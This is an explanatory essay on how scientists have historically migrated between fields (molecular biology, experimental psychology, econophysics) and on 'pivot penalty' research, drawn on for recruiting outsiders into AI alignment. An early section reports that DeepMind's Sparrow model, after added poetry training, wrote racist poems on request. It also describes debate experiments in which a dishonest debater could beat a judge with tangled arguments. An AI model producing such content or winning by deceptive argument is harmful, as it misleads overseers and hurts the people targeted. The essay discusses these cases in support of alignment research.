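# Historical migrations of scientists between fields and their lessons for AI alignment recruitment

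## What scientific migrations are and how far they can guide recruitment

A scientific migration is a lasting move by many researchers from one field into another. In the decades around the Second World War, physicists moved into biology and helped found molecular biology. From the 1980s, other physicists left for investment banks. These episodes interest people who want to bring researchers from other disciplines into AI alignment, because they are the closest thing to a record of earlier attempts. But the record is incomplete in systematic ways, so recruiters can learn less from it than they might expect from the famous stories.

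### Alignment research and why it looks for outsiders

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. The problem exists because developers train modern AI systems on data and on scores for their outputs, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A system that behaves well where they tested it may behave badly elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, gave an example in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Around 2022 he worked at the AI company DeepMind on a model called Sparrow, which his team had trained mostly to answer factual questions and to avoid racist statements. When the team added training in poetry, the model still gave acceptable factual answers but also produced racist poems on request. The problem is harder when systems are more capable than the people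 who check them, because those people can no longer tell good work from bad.

Irving argued for outside help in October 2025, when he was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of his talk, Irving and Lau say the whole field had so far received a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. A field where few people have tried few approaches may still have large discoveries that are easy to make. Irving and Lau point to theoretical computer science, where a single idea has sometimes made a hopeless problem tractable. Public-key cryptography, for example, rests on a few ideas about operations that are easy to perform and hard to reverse. They hope for similar advances from complexity theorists (who study how much computation a problem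 requires), learning theorists, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists.

Some alignment problems already fall within other disciplines. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at the AI company OpenAI, in which people argued for opposing answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the solution. The hope is that the honest debater wins, so that a weaker judge can supervise stronger debaters. Barnes found that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so tangled that neither side could locate the flaw. The experiments concerned human judgement, but they left open whether different rules would favour the honest side, which is a question for theorists.

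Proposals to bring outsiders into alignment differ on which outsiders are needed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have borrowed their picture of human values from economics without saying so, and calls for a wider range of disciplines to supply a better one. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) argues for AI systems that complement their users over long periods, and calls for help from human-computer interaction, cognitive science and organisational psychology. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced grants in February 2026 for work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. Irving has since hedged, describing his new organisation, Resolution, as "pivoting more to the machines", with money for automated research alongside human researchers. A recruiter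 therefore has to decide which gap a newcomer would fill before looking to earlier scientific migrations for guidance.

### The vocabulary of changing fields

The origin field is the one a migrant leaves, and the host field is the one they enter. A discipline, such as chemistry, has its own departments, degrees, journals and posts. A specialty is a smaller community of researchers, perhaps a few hundred people, who work on the same problems and read each other's work. It often has no department of its own.

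The difference matters when judging whether a migration succeeded. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual course of a new specialty. Researchers start on similar problems without knowing of one another and publish in scattered journals. Once they discover their common interest, they begin to talk and slowly agree on problems, definitions and techniques. Associations, conferences and journals follow, but the specialty rarely becomes a new discipline. So a migration that produced an active specialty but no departments has done about as well as most.

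A pivot is one researcher's move away from earlier work, whether large or small, temporary or permanent. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* (2024) profiles researchers who pivoted to very different degrees. Alexie Leauthaud, a cosmologist, was spending about a quarter of her research time on adaptation to climate change and the rest on astrophysics. Larry Abbott left particle physics for neuroscience and stayed. Both pivoted, but a migration requires many researchers to make a move like Abbott's in the same direction. The sociologist Michael Mulkay used the term "migration" in *Conceptual Displacement and Migration in Science* (1974).

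### People, tools and problems cross separately

Abbott is an example of a scientist who changed fields. In the mid-1980s he was a particle physicist at Brandeis University with no new data expected, and he began talking regularly with Eve Marder, who ran a neuroscience laboratory there. She tested one of his suggestions within a week and told him he was wrong. Getting an answer so quickly persuaded him to switch. He had no grants, students or reputation in neuroscience, but publishing with Marder gave him standing.

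Tools can move between fields without any scientists changing fields. The Carnegie Institution's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism in Washington was a centre of nuclear physics in the 1930s. By 1939, according to Carnegie Science, biological experiments were taking up roughly half the time on its new particle accelerator. The biologists needed the machine but didn't have to become physicists to use it. Some of the physicists later moved into biology themselves, and in 1946 the department opened a biophysics section.

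A problem crosses between fields when researchers in one field take up a question that belongs to another. *Opportunities in biophysics* (Morowitz, 1960) listed physicists whose new interests puzzled their colleagues, including George Gamow, an astrophysicist who had started to worry about coding in biological systems. Gamow wanted to know how the sequence of units in DNA specifies the sequence of units in a protein. Stated that way, the problem is a puzzle about codes, so he could work on it without ever having run a biological experiment.

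A recruiter who wants a technique from economics may need to bring over only the technique, and a joint project with someone who remains an economist would do. Persuading that economist to change fields demands far more of both sides. Problems are easy to move between fields in principle, but someone has to restate them first, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of earlier work, identifies translating ideas between domains as the main barrier to interdisciplinary cooperation.

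### The main historical cases

The dates below are approximate, since migrations rarely have a first or last day.

| Dates | Who moved | Into | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860s–1890s | Physiologists, mainly in Germany | Philosophy | A new discipline, experimental psychology |
| 1930s–1950s | Physicists | Biology | A large part in founding molecular biology |
| 1939–1945 | Physicists, biologists, mathematicians and others | Military operational research | Better tactics; many left at the war's end, but the field survived |
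| 1945–1970 | Students of a summer course on bacterial viruses at Cold Spring Harbor, New York | Bacterial genetics | A specialty with common methods |
| 1950s–1980s | Psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, philosophers and others | Cognitive science | A society and a journal, but weak integration |
| 1980s–2000s | Physicists and mathematicians | Finance | A permanent occupation, mostly outside universities |
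| 1980s onward | Physicists and computer scientists | Quantum computing | A lasting shared field |
| 1980s–2000s | Physicists, mathematicians and engineers | Neuroscience | A lasting specialty, computational neuroscience |
| 1980s–2000s | Computer scientists, mathematicians and physicists | Molecular biology | Bioinformatics: indispensable, often treated as a service |
| 1990s onward | Statistical physicists | Economics | Econophysics: active, with little influence on economists |

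Physicists appear in most of these rows. This may be because of something about physics itself, because universities trained so many physicists after 1945, or only because historians have found these migrations interesting. Whatever the reason, the record is a better guide to recruiting physicists than to recruiting philosophers or lawyers.

### How the record misleads

People remember successful migrations and forget failed ones. A group of chemists who spent three years on a geology problem, published two papers that nobody cited and went back to chemistry would leave almost no trace. Journalism about individual scientists also concentrates on successes. Hagan's *Switching Fields* is subtitled "The Key To Success For Some Scientists", and Brown's *Changing Disciplines Can Offer Personal And Professional Satisfaction* profiles a man who moved contentedly from physics to meteorology to genetics.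 The Physics Today article is more candid about the drawbacks. Its interviewees describe lost citations and old colleagues who think a person who has moved is washed up, but nearly all of them changed fields successfully. Richard Taylor, a physicist whose changes of direction went well, told the magazine that he does not know how much his colleagues and university would have tolerated otherwise.

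Irving and Lau's appeal to cryptography also has this weakness, because it starts from problems that a new idea helped solve. To estimate the odds for alignment, one would also want to know how many problems attracted clever outsiders and remained unsolved.

Founders also write the histories of their fields. The best-known early account of how physicists entered molecular biology is *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a 1966 volume for the sixtieth birthday of Max Delbrück, the physicist at the centre of the group it describes. Members of that group edited it and wrote much of it. John Kendrew, who had worked out the structure of a protein with X-rays, complained in a review that it neglected his side of the subject. Founders' memoirs can be accurate, but founders explain the outcome by what they did and noticed, and say less about rivals or about the money that was available to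 everyone. A historian may see the same years quite differently. Rasmussen (1997) titled a study of the boom in American biophysics *The Midcentury Biophysics Bubble*.

Even before they move, scientists who change direction differ from those who stay. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that scientists with many citations per paper switch less at every stage of a career. Frequent switching is associated with low productivity among younger scientists and high productivity among older ones. Gautheron (2023) found that scientists with diverse social capital tended to change their research interests more, while those in powerful positions tended to keep steadier agendas. Funders can add to these differences by selecting whom they support. The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowship, which pays established researchers to spend a year learning a new field, requires evidence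 of success in a quantitative field, so good results among its fellows would be weak evidence of what the fellowship could do for anyone else.

### Why a trait common among successes may not cause success

Suppose that 100 groups of researchers attempt a migration, ten succeed, and people remember only those ten. A historian studies them and finds that in eight, the newcomers had a mentor in the host field, as Abbott had Marder. This looks like strong evidence that mentors help migrations succeed.

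It is not evidence either way until someone finds out how many of the 100 attempts had mentors. Call that number *m*. The success rate with a mentor is 8 divided by *m*, and without one it is 2 divided by (100 − *m*). Three invented values of *m* give three different lessons:

| Attempts with a mentor | Success rate with a mentor | Success rate without | What mentors appear to do |
|---|---|---|---|
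| 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 60 (about 3%) | Help a great deal |
| 80 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | Nothing |
| 90 | 8 of 90 (about 9%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | Harm |

The ten remembered cases look the same in every row. If most newcomers find mentors anyway, most of those who succeed and most of those who fail will have had mentors.

The real situation is probably worse, because not every success is remembered. If 20 attempts succeeded, ten with mentors and ten without, people might remember eight of the first ten but only two of the second, because a famous mentor makes a better story. The historian would then see the same eight out of ten with mentors, even though the successes were evenly split.

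### What failed and partial cases add

Counting the failures can overturn the popular belief that outsiders, even if many of them fail, produce more than their share of brilliant work. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) followed people who applied to doctoral programmes outside their earlier discipline, including those who later dropped out. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than students who had not changed discipline, and no more likely to reach exceptional publication or citation impact.

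The choice of comparison affects the results as much as the method of counting does. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists with their own earlier selves and found that larger changes of direction went with larger gains in citations. This is compatible with the doctoral study's seemingly opposite result, because a scientist whose early papers drew little notice has more reason to move and more room to improve, and anyone who moved and stopped publishing has no later papers to compare. The doctoral study is more useful to recruiters, who also need to account for recruits who leave.

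No one has a full list of attempted migrations, so for whole fields the best available substitute is to compare a few failed or partial cases with the successes. This can show that a mentor is not enough, if newcomers who had one still failed, or not necessary, if newcomers succeeded without one, but it can't give a success rate. Even if mentors were clearly more common in the successes, the reason might be that good mentors pick promising newcomers. And ten cases that differ in period, funding and subject will show some neat patterns by chance alone.

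Migrations that partly succeeded are often the most informative, because one can see how far the newcomers got. They may have solved a problem but found no permanent posts, or found posts but no readers in the host field, and those failures call for different remedies. It also helps to compare migrations that began in the same field. Physicists moved into both finance and economics in the 1990s, with much the same mathematics and an interest in the same markets. Banks hired many of them, while economists mostly ignored them, so the physicists' training probably doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is what each host wanted and was willing to pay for.

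## Predicting which scientists will change fields

Sociologists have proposed several theories of why scientists leave one field for another, most based on a few cases. The best known is that scientists move when their careers are blocked, and its main case is the origin of experimental psychology in nineteenth-century Germany. Rival theories attribute migration to exhausted research problems or to discontent among senior researchers, so they predict that different people will move.

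### Blocked careers and the first experimental psychologists

In the early nineteenth century, psychology was a branch of philosophy. Immanuel Kant had argued that it could never become an experimental science, partly because observing a state of mind changes it. But physiologists had begun to measure the senses. In 1834 E. H. Weber reported that the smallest increase in a weight that a person can notice is a constant fraction of that weight. Someone who can only just tell 31 grams from 30 will only just tell 62 from 60. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*, this seemed to show that experiments could find mathematical regularities in the mind.

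Wilhelm Wundt trained in medicine and became assistant to the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz at Heidelberg in 1858. When Helmholtz left for Berlin in 1871, the university passed Wundt over for the vacant chair. He took a chair of philosophy at Zürich in 1874 and another at Leipzig a year later. In 1879 Leipzig recognised his small room of equipment as a laboratory, the world's first for psychology.

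In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) asked why psychology began as a science in Germany when people elsewhere had similar ideas. They argued that physiology there had high standing but few openings, because fairly young men already held the chairs, while philosophy had lower standing but better prospects. A physiologist who took a philosophy chair gained a post but lost prestige, and he could regain some of it by bringing his laboratory methods with him. Ben-David and Collins called this role hybridisation, in which a person creates a new professional role by applying the methods of their old one to the subject of the one they move into. Their theory predicts that people will move from a prestigious field with few posts to a less prestigious one with more when promotion in their own field has stalled.

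The new role spread. Kusch (1995), in *Psychologism*, cites a count made at the time: experimental psychologists held three of the 39 full chairs of philosophy at German universities in 1892 and ten of 44 in 1913. The number held by everyone else fell from 36 to 34, although the total had grown. Seven of the ten psychologists were students of Wundt or of his students. In 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against giving any more philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. Wundt, who did most to found the discipline, also opposed separating it from philosophy, because he thought that psychologists and philosophers needed each other's knowledge.

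Historians have found weaknesses in the explanation. Dorothy Ross and Mitchell Ash pointed out that competition for philosophy posts was also severe, and that a laboratory specialty often helped a philosopher stand out. In *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), Ash doubted that the theory applied to anyone except Wundt. The biographies support him. Of the six men historians usually credit with establishing the new psychology, only Wundt lacked a formal education in philosophy. Franz Brentano, for example, was a philosopher who wanted to borrow the methods of the natural sciences, not a physiologist in search of a post.

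Even Wundt fits the theory imperfectly. He first lectured on psychology in 1862 and published a book of lectures on the human and animal mind in 1863, eight years before Heidelberg passed him over. His blocked career can't have caused his interest in psychology, though it may explain why he pursued it from a chair of philosophy. This suggests a narrower version of the theory, in which a shortage of posts mainly moves people who are already interested in another field.

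### Exhausted problems and gradual moves

Michael Mulkay, who wrote about "migration" in the 1970s, put more weight on the supply of good research problems than on the supply of jobs. In his account, science grows by branching into new problem areas when researchers notice something unexplained or acquire a new technique. Early arrivals in an area make the most important discoveries. Later arrivals find less, and some eventually leave for a newer area.

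*Problem Areas and Research Networks in Science* (1975), by Michael Mulkay, Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar, describes which scientists move into a new research area. Some leave areas where results have become less significant or few promising ideas remain to try. Others know a technique that could be useful elsewhere, or have had their work interrupted by outside events. Both of these last two circumstances applied in radio astronomy, which Mulkay studied with David Edge. The Second World War took physicists away from their research and taught them to build radar, and afterwards some of them used radar equipment and skills to study the sky.

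Mulkay's theory accounts for people whom Ben-David and Collins's theory would miss, such as Larry Abbott, who already had a university post in particle physics but no prospect of new data.

Thomas Gieryn noted in *Problem Retention and Problem Change in Science* (1978) that most scientists work on several problems at once, so they can change direction gradually. A scientist may add a problem to the set (accretion), replace one problem with another (selective substitution) or let one lapse (selective disengagement). Gieryn also explained that scientists stay with familiar problems because they can keep using the skills, equipment and contacts they have built up. His account implies that a scientist who changes fields will usually have a side project first, but that most side projects will not lead to another discipline. A study of 103,246 physicists by Alberto Aleta and colleagues, which Gautheron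 summarises, is consistent with this. Over their careers, most of the physicists moved to entirely different topics, but often within the same broad area of physics.

To study how scientists respond when their field's prospects change, Gautheron compared what 2,195 high-energy physicists published between 2000 and 2009 with what they published between 2015 and 2019. In the meantime, the Large Hadron Collider, the largest particle accelerator, had found only what existing theory predicted, while new ways to study the universe had become available. Many physicists turned to dark matter, and some string theorists turned to black holes. They tended to choose topics where they could reuse what they knew, as one would expect if scientists consider how much they would have to learn before they switch.

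The links between varied collaborators and change, and between large networks and stability, were stronger for moves between distant topics. But Gautheron included only physicists who kept publishing in high-energy physics, whose median time in research was 23 years by 2015. Physicists who left for biology or banking are missing, so his findings are better evidence about moves within a field than about departures from it.

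### From scattered researchers to a specialty

The chance of recruiting someone also depends on how far the new field has developed. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, studied the phage group, the circle of researchers on bacterial viruses who helped found molecular biology. He traced who talked to whom, who wrote papers together, who trained whom and who worked in the same place, and divided the group's growth into four stages:

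- **Loose group.** A few people work on similar problems, mostly without regular contact.
- **Network.** They begin to correspond, visit one another and recommend students.
- **Cluster.** Members gather at a few institutions, train students together and become aware of themselves as a group.
- **Specialty.** The field has regular posts, meetings and courses of training, and its members disperse because they no longer depend on a few centres.

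Migrants matter most in the first two stages, when the field has no students of its own. They arrive through personal contacts, since little else attracts them. Ash describes a network of such contacts among the early psychologists. Carl Stumpf in Berlin took one assistant after another from G. E. Müller's institute in Göttingen, and the younger psychologists seem to have thought this normal. By the last stage, most newcomers are students who never belonged to another field.

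Mullins based his stages on a group that succeeded, so they describe how such a group can grow, but not how many loosely connected groups never become more organized.

### Complaints from senior researchers

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treated new fields as something like protest movements. By a scientific or intellectual movement they meant a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other researchers. A migration that nobody resists therefore falls outside the theory. They drew on failed movements as well as successful ones, which makes their evidence less one-sided than Mullins's, and offered four propositions:

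- A movement is more likely to start when high-status researchers have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. Breaking with one's colleagues is risky, and a grievance supplies a reason to take the risk.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members can obtain posts, money, prestige and places to publish.
- It is more likely to succeed when members have places, such as laboratories, conferences and departments, where they can spend time with potential recruits.
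- Its success depends on members presenting their ideas in a way that speaks to the concerns of the researchers they want to persuade.

Only the first proposition in Frickel and Gross's paper concerns who starts a movement. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's published notes on the paper, they thought that older, eminent researchers were best placed to lead because they had more freedom and resources. They thought well-connected younger researchers were almost as well placed, but had less protection from the pressures of the field.

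The philosopher Daniel Little objected in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (Understanding Society, 2014) that this was hardly a general theory. He saw it as a set of generalisations about favourable conditions, with little detail on how particular institutions and networks had produced particular changes. Without that detail, a recruiter who learns that contact with potential recruits helps still doesn't know whether a weekend conference is enough or whether people need to share a laboratory for a year.

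In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel said that case studies reveal little about wider conditions, and that he wanted to see research comparing disciplines, countries and periods. He suspected that movements come in waves, as political protests do. For example, new interdisciplinary social sciences seemed to cluster in the 1930s, and new degree programmes such as women's studies in the 1970s. However, he had not yet found a way to identify movements systematically.

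### Cooperating before there is a common theory

Scientists who change fields and their new colleagues rarely agree at first on how to describe the problem. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison explained how they can work together anyway. He borrowed the idea from anthropology that two peoples can trade goods even when they disagree about what the goods mean, as long as they agree on the terms of exchange. Galison used the term "trading zone" for a setting in which scientific groups with different theories cooperate through a limited shared language.

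One of his examples comes from the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where physicists and radio engineers needed to know how microwaves behaved in metal pipes of awkward shapes. A physicist would naturally try to calculate the electromagnetic field throughout the pipe, while an engineer mostly wanted to know the output for a given input. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to do the field calculation and then express its result as an equivalent electrical circuit. Engineers could combine that circuit with others by their usual rules, without knowing the field theory behind it.

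Galison compared such shared languages to pidgins, the simplified languages that traders develop. If people use one for long enough, it can grow into something like a creole, a full language that newcomers learn as their first. A trading zone can become a field in this way, but it can also remain a useful arrangement between people who stay in their original fields.

Someone still has to understand both sides. In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins (not Ben-David's co-author) and Robert Evans introduced the term interactional expertise for the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to do its research. They distinguished it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the research. Collins had spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and he tested his command of their field. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered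 the same questions in writing, and nine physicists tried to tell whose answers were whose. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

The test was small and involved only one sociologist, who was unusually persistent, but it does show that long conversation can teach a person a great deal about a field. A scientist who wants to change fields and has learned this much is about halfway there. They can tell which problems matter and whom to ask, but they have yet to show that they can solve any.

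### What would separate the theories

The sharpest disagreement is between Ben-David and Collins, who expect scientists to leave crowded fields with few posts, and Frickel and Gross, who expect high-status researchers with complaints to start movements. In the history of psychology, Wundt, whose career had stalled at Heidelberg, fits the first theory. Brentano, a full professor in Vienna who believed that philosophy was in decline, fits the second. He asked the Austrian government for a psychology laboratory in the mid-1870s, before Wundt had one. Kusch quotes his later complaint that Vienna would have led every German university if the ministry had listened. Brentano had the status and the grievance but not the laboratory, as Frickel and Gross's proposition about resources would predict.

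Both theories could be right about different people. Senior researchers may start a movement, and juniors without prospects may make up most of its members. This is consistent with Frickel and Gross, who, according to the notes in *R5*, say that a tight job market encourages dissent and that lower-status members do much of a movement's routine research and organising.

To find out whether blocked careers or grievances lead scientists to change fields, one would need a list of everyone in the origin field before the migration began, including those who stayed, with their rank, prospects and published views on the state of the field. A sudden hiring freeze would then make a good test. If blocked careers drive migration, departures should rise soon after the freeze among people without permanent posts, mostly to fields that are hiring. If grievances start migrations, the earliest movers should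 hold secure posts and publish their complaints before they leave. Complaints published afterwards are much weaker evidence, because people who have changed fields have a motive to criticise the one they left.

Existing evidence falls well short of this. Gautheron found that well-connected physicists changed their research agendas less, which is slight evidence against the idea that powerful people move. But a movement may need only two or three eminent founders, too few to noticeably affect an average over 2,195 people. He also found no clear effect of staying at one institution after controlling for career length. This is weak evidence against the blocked-careers theory, since his sample left out the people most likely to have given up on the field.

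### Signs a recruiter can look for

Some signs concern a whole origin field, and a recruiter can check them before approaching anyone:

- **Posts.** Compare the number of new doctorates with the number of permanent openings, and look at the ages of the people who hold the posts. A department of forty-year-old professors is worse news for a junior researcher than a department of sixty-year-olds.
- **Problems.** Ask when the field next expects important data or a new method. A ten-year wait for the next experiment may unsettle even people with secure jobs.
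- **Complaints.** Read what eminent members have published about the direction of the field. They may be willing to start something, or to send their students.

The best individual sign that a scientist will change fields is probably a side project in the host field, such as a joint paper or a conference talk, because the scientist has already begun learning the field. Having collaborators with varied expertise is also encouraging, while a long list of collaborators in one specialty suggests that a move is less likely. An hour's conversation with a specialist in the host field can show how much a candidate understands, but it can't replace a trial piece of research.

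The recruiter should also count the posts in the host field. By 1909 Wundt had employed seventeen assistants in the world's most famous psychology laboratory. Ash reports that five of them ended up teaching at Leipzig, four went abroad and only three got permanent positions at other German-speaking universities. The other five apparently did not go into psychology.

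## Estimating what a change of field costs

Scientists who find a post in a new field still lose something by moving, because their skills, contacts and reputation count for less there and they compete with people who have worked on the field's problems for years. Researchers who study science statistically have measured part of this loss. They find that the further a piece of work lies from its author's earlier work, the less impact it tends to have, and they call this the pivot penalty.

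### How far a scientist has moved

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a researcher has moved from their earlier work. For each author on a paper, it compares the journals cited in that paper with the journals cited in the author's work from the previous three years. If a biologist writes a paper on economics, for example, most of the journals it cites will be new to them.

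Let **a** be the list of shares that each journal had in the author's earlier references, and **b** the list of shares in the new paper. Then:

pivot = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Multiplying the two shares for each journal and adding up the results gives **a** · **b**. The length |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squared shares in **a**. The fraction, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's earlier work, which makes the pivot 0. When the paper cites no journal that the author had cited before, the fraction is 0 and the pivot is 1.

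Suppose there are only four journals:

| Journal | Share of earlier references | Share of new references | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.05. The two square roots are about 0.68 and 0.73, which multiply to about 0.50. Dividing 0.05 by 0.50 gives a similarity of about 0.10, so the pivot is about 0.90. This author has stopped citing their old favourite, journal A, and now relies mostly on a journal they had never cited before.

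For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues usually averaged the authors' pivots. If a newcomer with a pivot of 0.9 writes with a specialist whose pivot is 0.1, their paper has a pivot of 0.5.

The measure picks up changes in what people cite, which can happen without a change of field. A chemist who adopts a new statistical method may cite statistics journals with no intention of leaving chemistry. The measure is also very fine-grained, because the data contain 40,225 journals. When Hill and colleagues replaced the journals with 154 broad fields, most pivots looked smaller, but papers with larger pivots still had less impact.

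### Impact falls with distance

The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year, so a paper picked at random has a 5% chance of being high-impact. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025), 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest.

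Ordinary papers show the same pattern. Hill and colleagues found that papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer.

These figures leave out papers that no journal accepted. To estimate how many there were, Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before publication). Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were eventually published, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. If about two-thirds of all papers with the largest pivots were published, counting the unpublished ones would lower the 2.2% to about 1.5%.

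The penalty might arise because weaker scientists pivot more, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. Physics World reports that an author's low-pivot papers were 2.1% more likely to be high-impact and their high-pivot papers 1.8% less likely. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, the gap within one author's work is about 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 points across all papers. So differences between scientists explain some of the penalty, but probably not most of it.

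The penalty has also become more noticeable over time, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, a summary of a Nature editorial. The data begin in 1970, so they don't cover the physicists who moved into biology in the 1940s. But if the trend goes back that far, those early migrants faced a smaller penalty than people who attempt such moves now.

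### Leaving discredited work and joining an urgent field

Comparing a scientist's own papers doesn't isolate the effect of changing fields, because people may move when they are already running out of ideas, and their next papers might have done badly even if they had stayed. The ideal test would study scientists who were pushed out of their old work at a time they didn't choose.

Retractions come close to this, because they give people who were building on the retracted paper a reason to work on something else. Hill and colleagues identified 13,455 retracted papers and 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction, excluding the papers' own authors. They compared these researchers with others who had similar publication records and had cited different papers from the same journal and year. After the retractions, the affected researchers moved further from their earlier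 work than the comparison group did, and the impact of their papers fell.

This makes it hard to argue that the penalty is due only to bad timing, but it doesn't prove that moving caused the whole fall. A retraction can also ruin a half-finished project or make a researcher's existing papers look less reliable, and either could reduce the impact of later work. Researchers forced to move by a retraction may also have had less time to prepare than those who chose to move.

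The COVID-19 pandemic instead pulled scientists towards a new subject. Hill and colleagues compared about 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. Some scientists moved much further from their earlier work than others to write about COVID-19, with pivots of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95 in three examples that Hill and colleagues give.

These papers were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by its journal, using the share of the journal's earlier papers that had reached the top 5%. On average, COVID-19 papers did better than others, but their impact still fell the further researchers had moved from their earlier work. An important subject can evidently raise the impact of newcomers' work, but researchers who already worked on something close to it have an advantage. COVID-19 papers may also have done better partly because editors of prestigious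 journals were keen to publish on the pandemic in 2020.

Scientists moved to work on COVID-19 very quickly and in very large numbers. This was a migration only if many of them stayed, which publications from a single year can't show. A virologist who began studying the new coronavirus probably had good reason to continue, whereas an economist who wrote one paper on lockdowns could easily return to earlier work.

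### Money and new co-authors

Giving newcomers colleagues and funds may not remove the penalty for changing fields. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty remained after they allowed for team size, the number of new co-authors, whether the paper had funding, and the authors' career stage and earlier impact. In the COVID-19 papers, too, impact fell with distance whether or not the work had funding.

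This is weaker evidence against helping newcomers than it may seem. A physicist's existing physics grant would count as funding even if it did nothing to prepare them for biology. A new co-author might be another newcomer, or a specialist who read the draft once. Neither measure is good evidence of what happens when a funder pays for two years of learning, or when an experienced host works with a newcomer every week.

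Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, recommended in Physics World that scientists changing fields get funding, protected time to explore new ideas and an established scholar in the host field to work with. His advice is reasonable, but the study did not test it. Research on collaborators mostly concerns whether scientists move at all. Tripodi and colleagues, whose work Gautheron summarises, found that physicists were more likely to explore areas their collaborators connected them to, especially areas far from their own specialty. That suggests that collaborators make a move more likely, but it doesn't show that they make it more successful.

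Wang also advised researchers to anchor new work in the conventions of either their old field or their new one. Earlier research had found that high-impact papers tend to combine mostly familiar sources with a few unusual pairings. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots had many unusual pairings but lacked the familiar base. Wang's advice might therefore help, although a substantial penalty remained after Hill and colleagues accounted for both features.

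### Changing discipline before a research career begins

Established scientists who change fields leave a reputation behind. Most doctoral applicants don't have one yet, so changing fields might harm them less. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Sidney Xiang and colleagues analysed 171,347 applications to one large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

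Xiang and colleagues measured distance by how much the vocabulary of published abstracts differed between the two subjects. The average change of subject scored 0.305 on their scale, about the same as going from physics to astronomy. Psychology to neuroscience scored 0.64. (These numbers aren't comparable with the pivots that Hill and colleagues calculated from journals.)

Applicants who changed subject were only slightly less likely to be admitted. The university accepted 15% of applications overall. After allowing for grades, test scores and other characteristics, an applicant making the average change had a chance of admission 0.80 percentage points lower than one who stayed in the same subject. Lowering an applicant's undergraduate grade average by 0.06 on a four-point scale would have the same effect on admission.

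Among students who enrolled, those who had made the average change had a 10.7% lower graduation hazard, which is the rate at which students who have not yet graduated do so at a given time. If 30% of the remaining students who had stayed in their subject graduated in a particular year, about 27% of those who had changed would. Slow progress and dropping out both lower the hazard, so the figure doesn't mean that 10.7% fewer students finished.

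The students who had changed subject did not differ significantly from the others in how much they published or how often other researchers cited them. This may partly be because publication counts are a crude measure at this stage. The database had no matching author for 28.4% of the enrolled students, and Xiang and colleagues counted these students as having published nothing.

A recommender in the target field may reduce how much changing subject hurts an applicant's chances of admission. The average change of subject lowered those chances by about 1.07 percentage points without such a recommender and 0.27 with one. The difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, although it was on two others. Even if the difference is real, the letter may not be the cause. An applicant recommended by a neuroscientist has usually taken a neuroscientist's course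 or worked in a laboratory, and the admissions committee may be responding to that experience.

The results on graduation have a similar problem. Admissions committees may accept applicants from other subjects only when they see unusual promise, so the enrolled students would be better than typical applicants who change subject. Xiang and colleagues therefore think the disadvantages of changing subject are probably larger than they measured. They also warn that something else, such as a taste for novelty, might make people both more likely to change subject and less likely to finish a degree.

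Unlike the established scientists in other research, the applicants in this study had little reputation to lose, so a lost reputation can't fully explain why newcomers struggle. Missing training is a more likely cause, and recruiting people when they are young doesn't remove it.

### What it takes to redirect a scientist with money

A funder can try to compensate scientists for changing fields. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, does this when it reserves grant money for a chosen topic. Such a call for proposals typically offers about $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children, according to *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an LSE article by the economist Kyle Myers.

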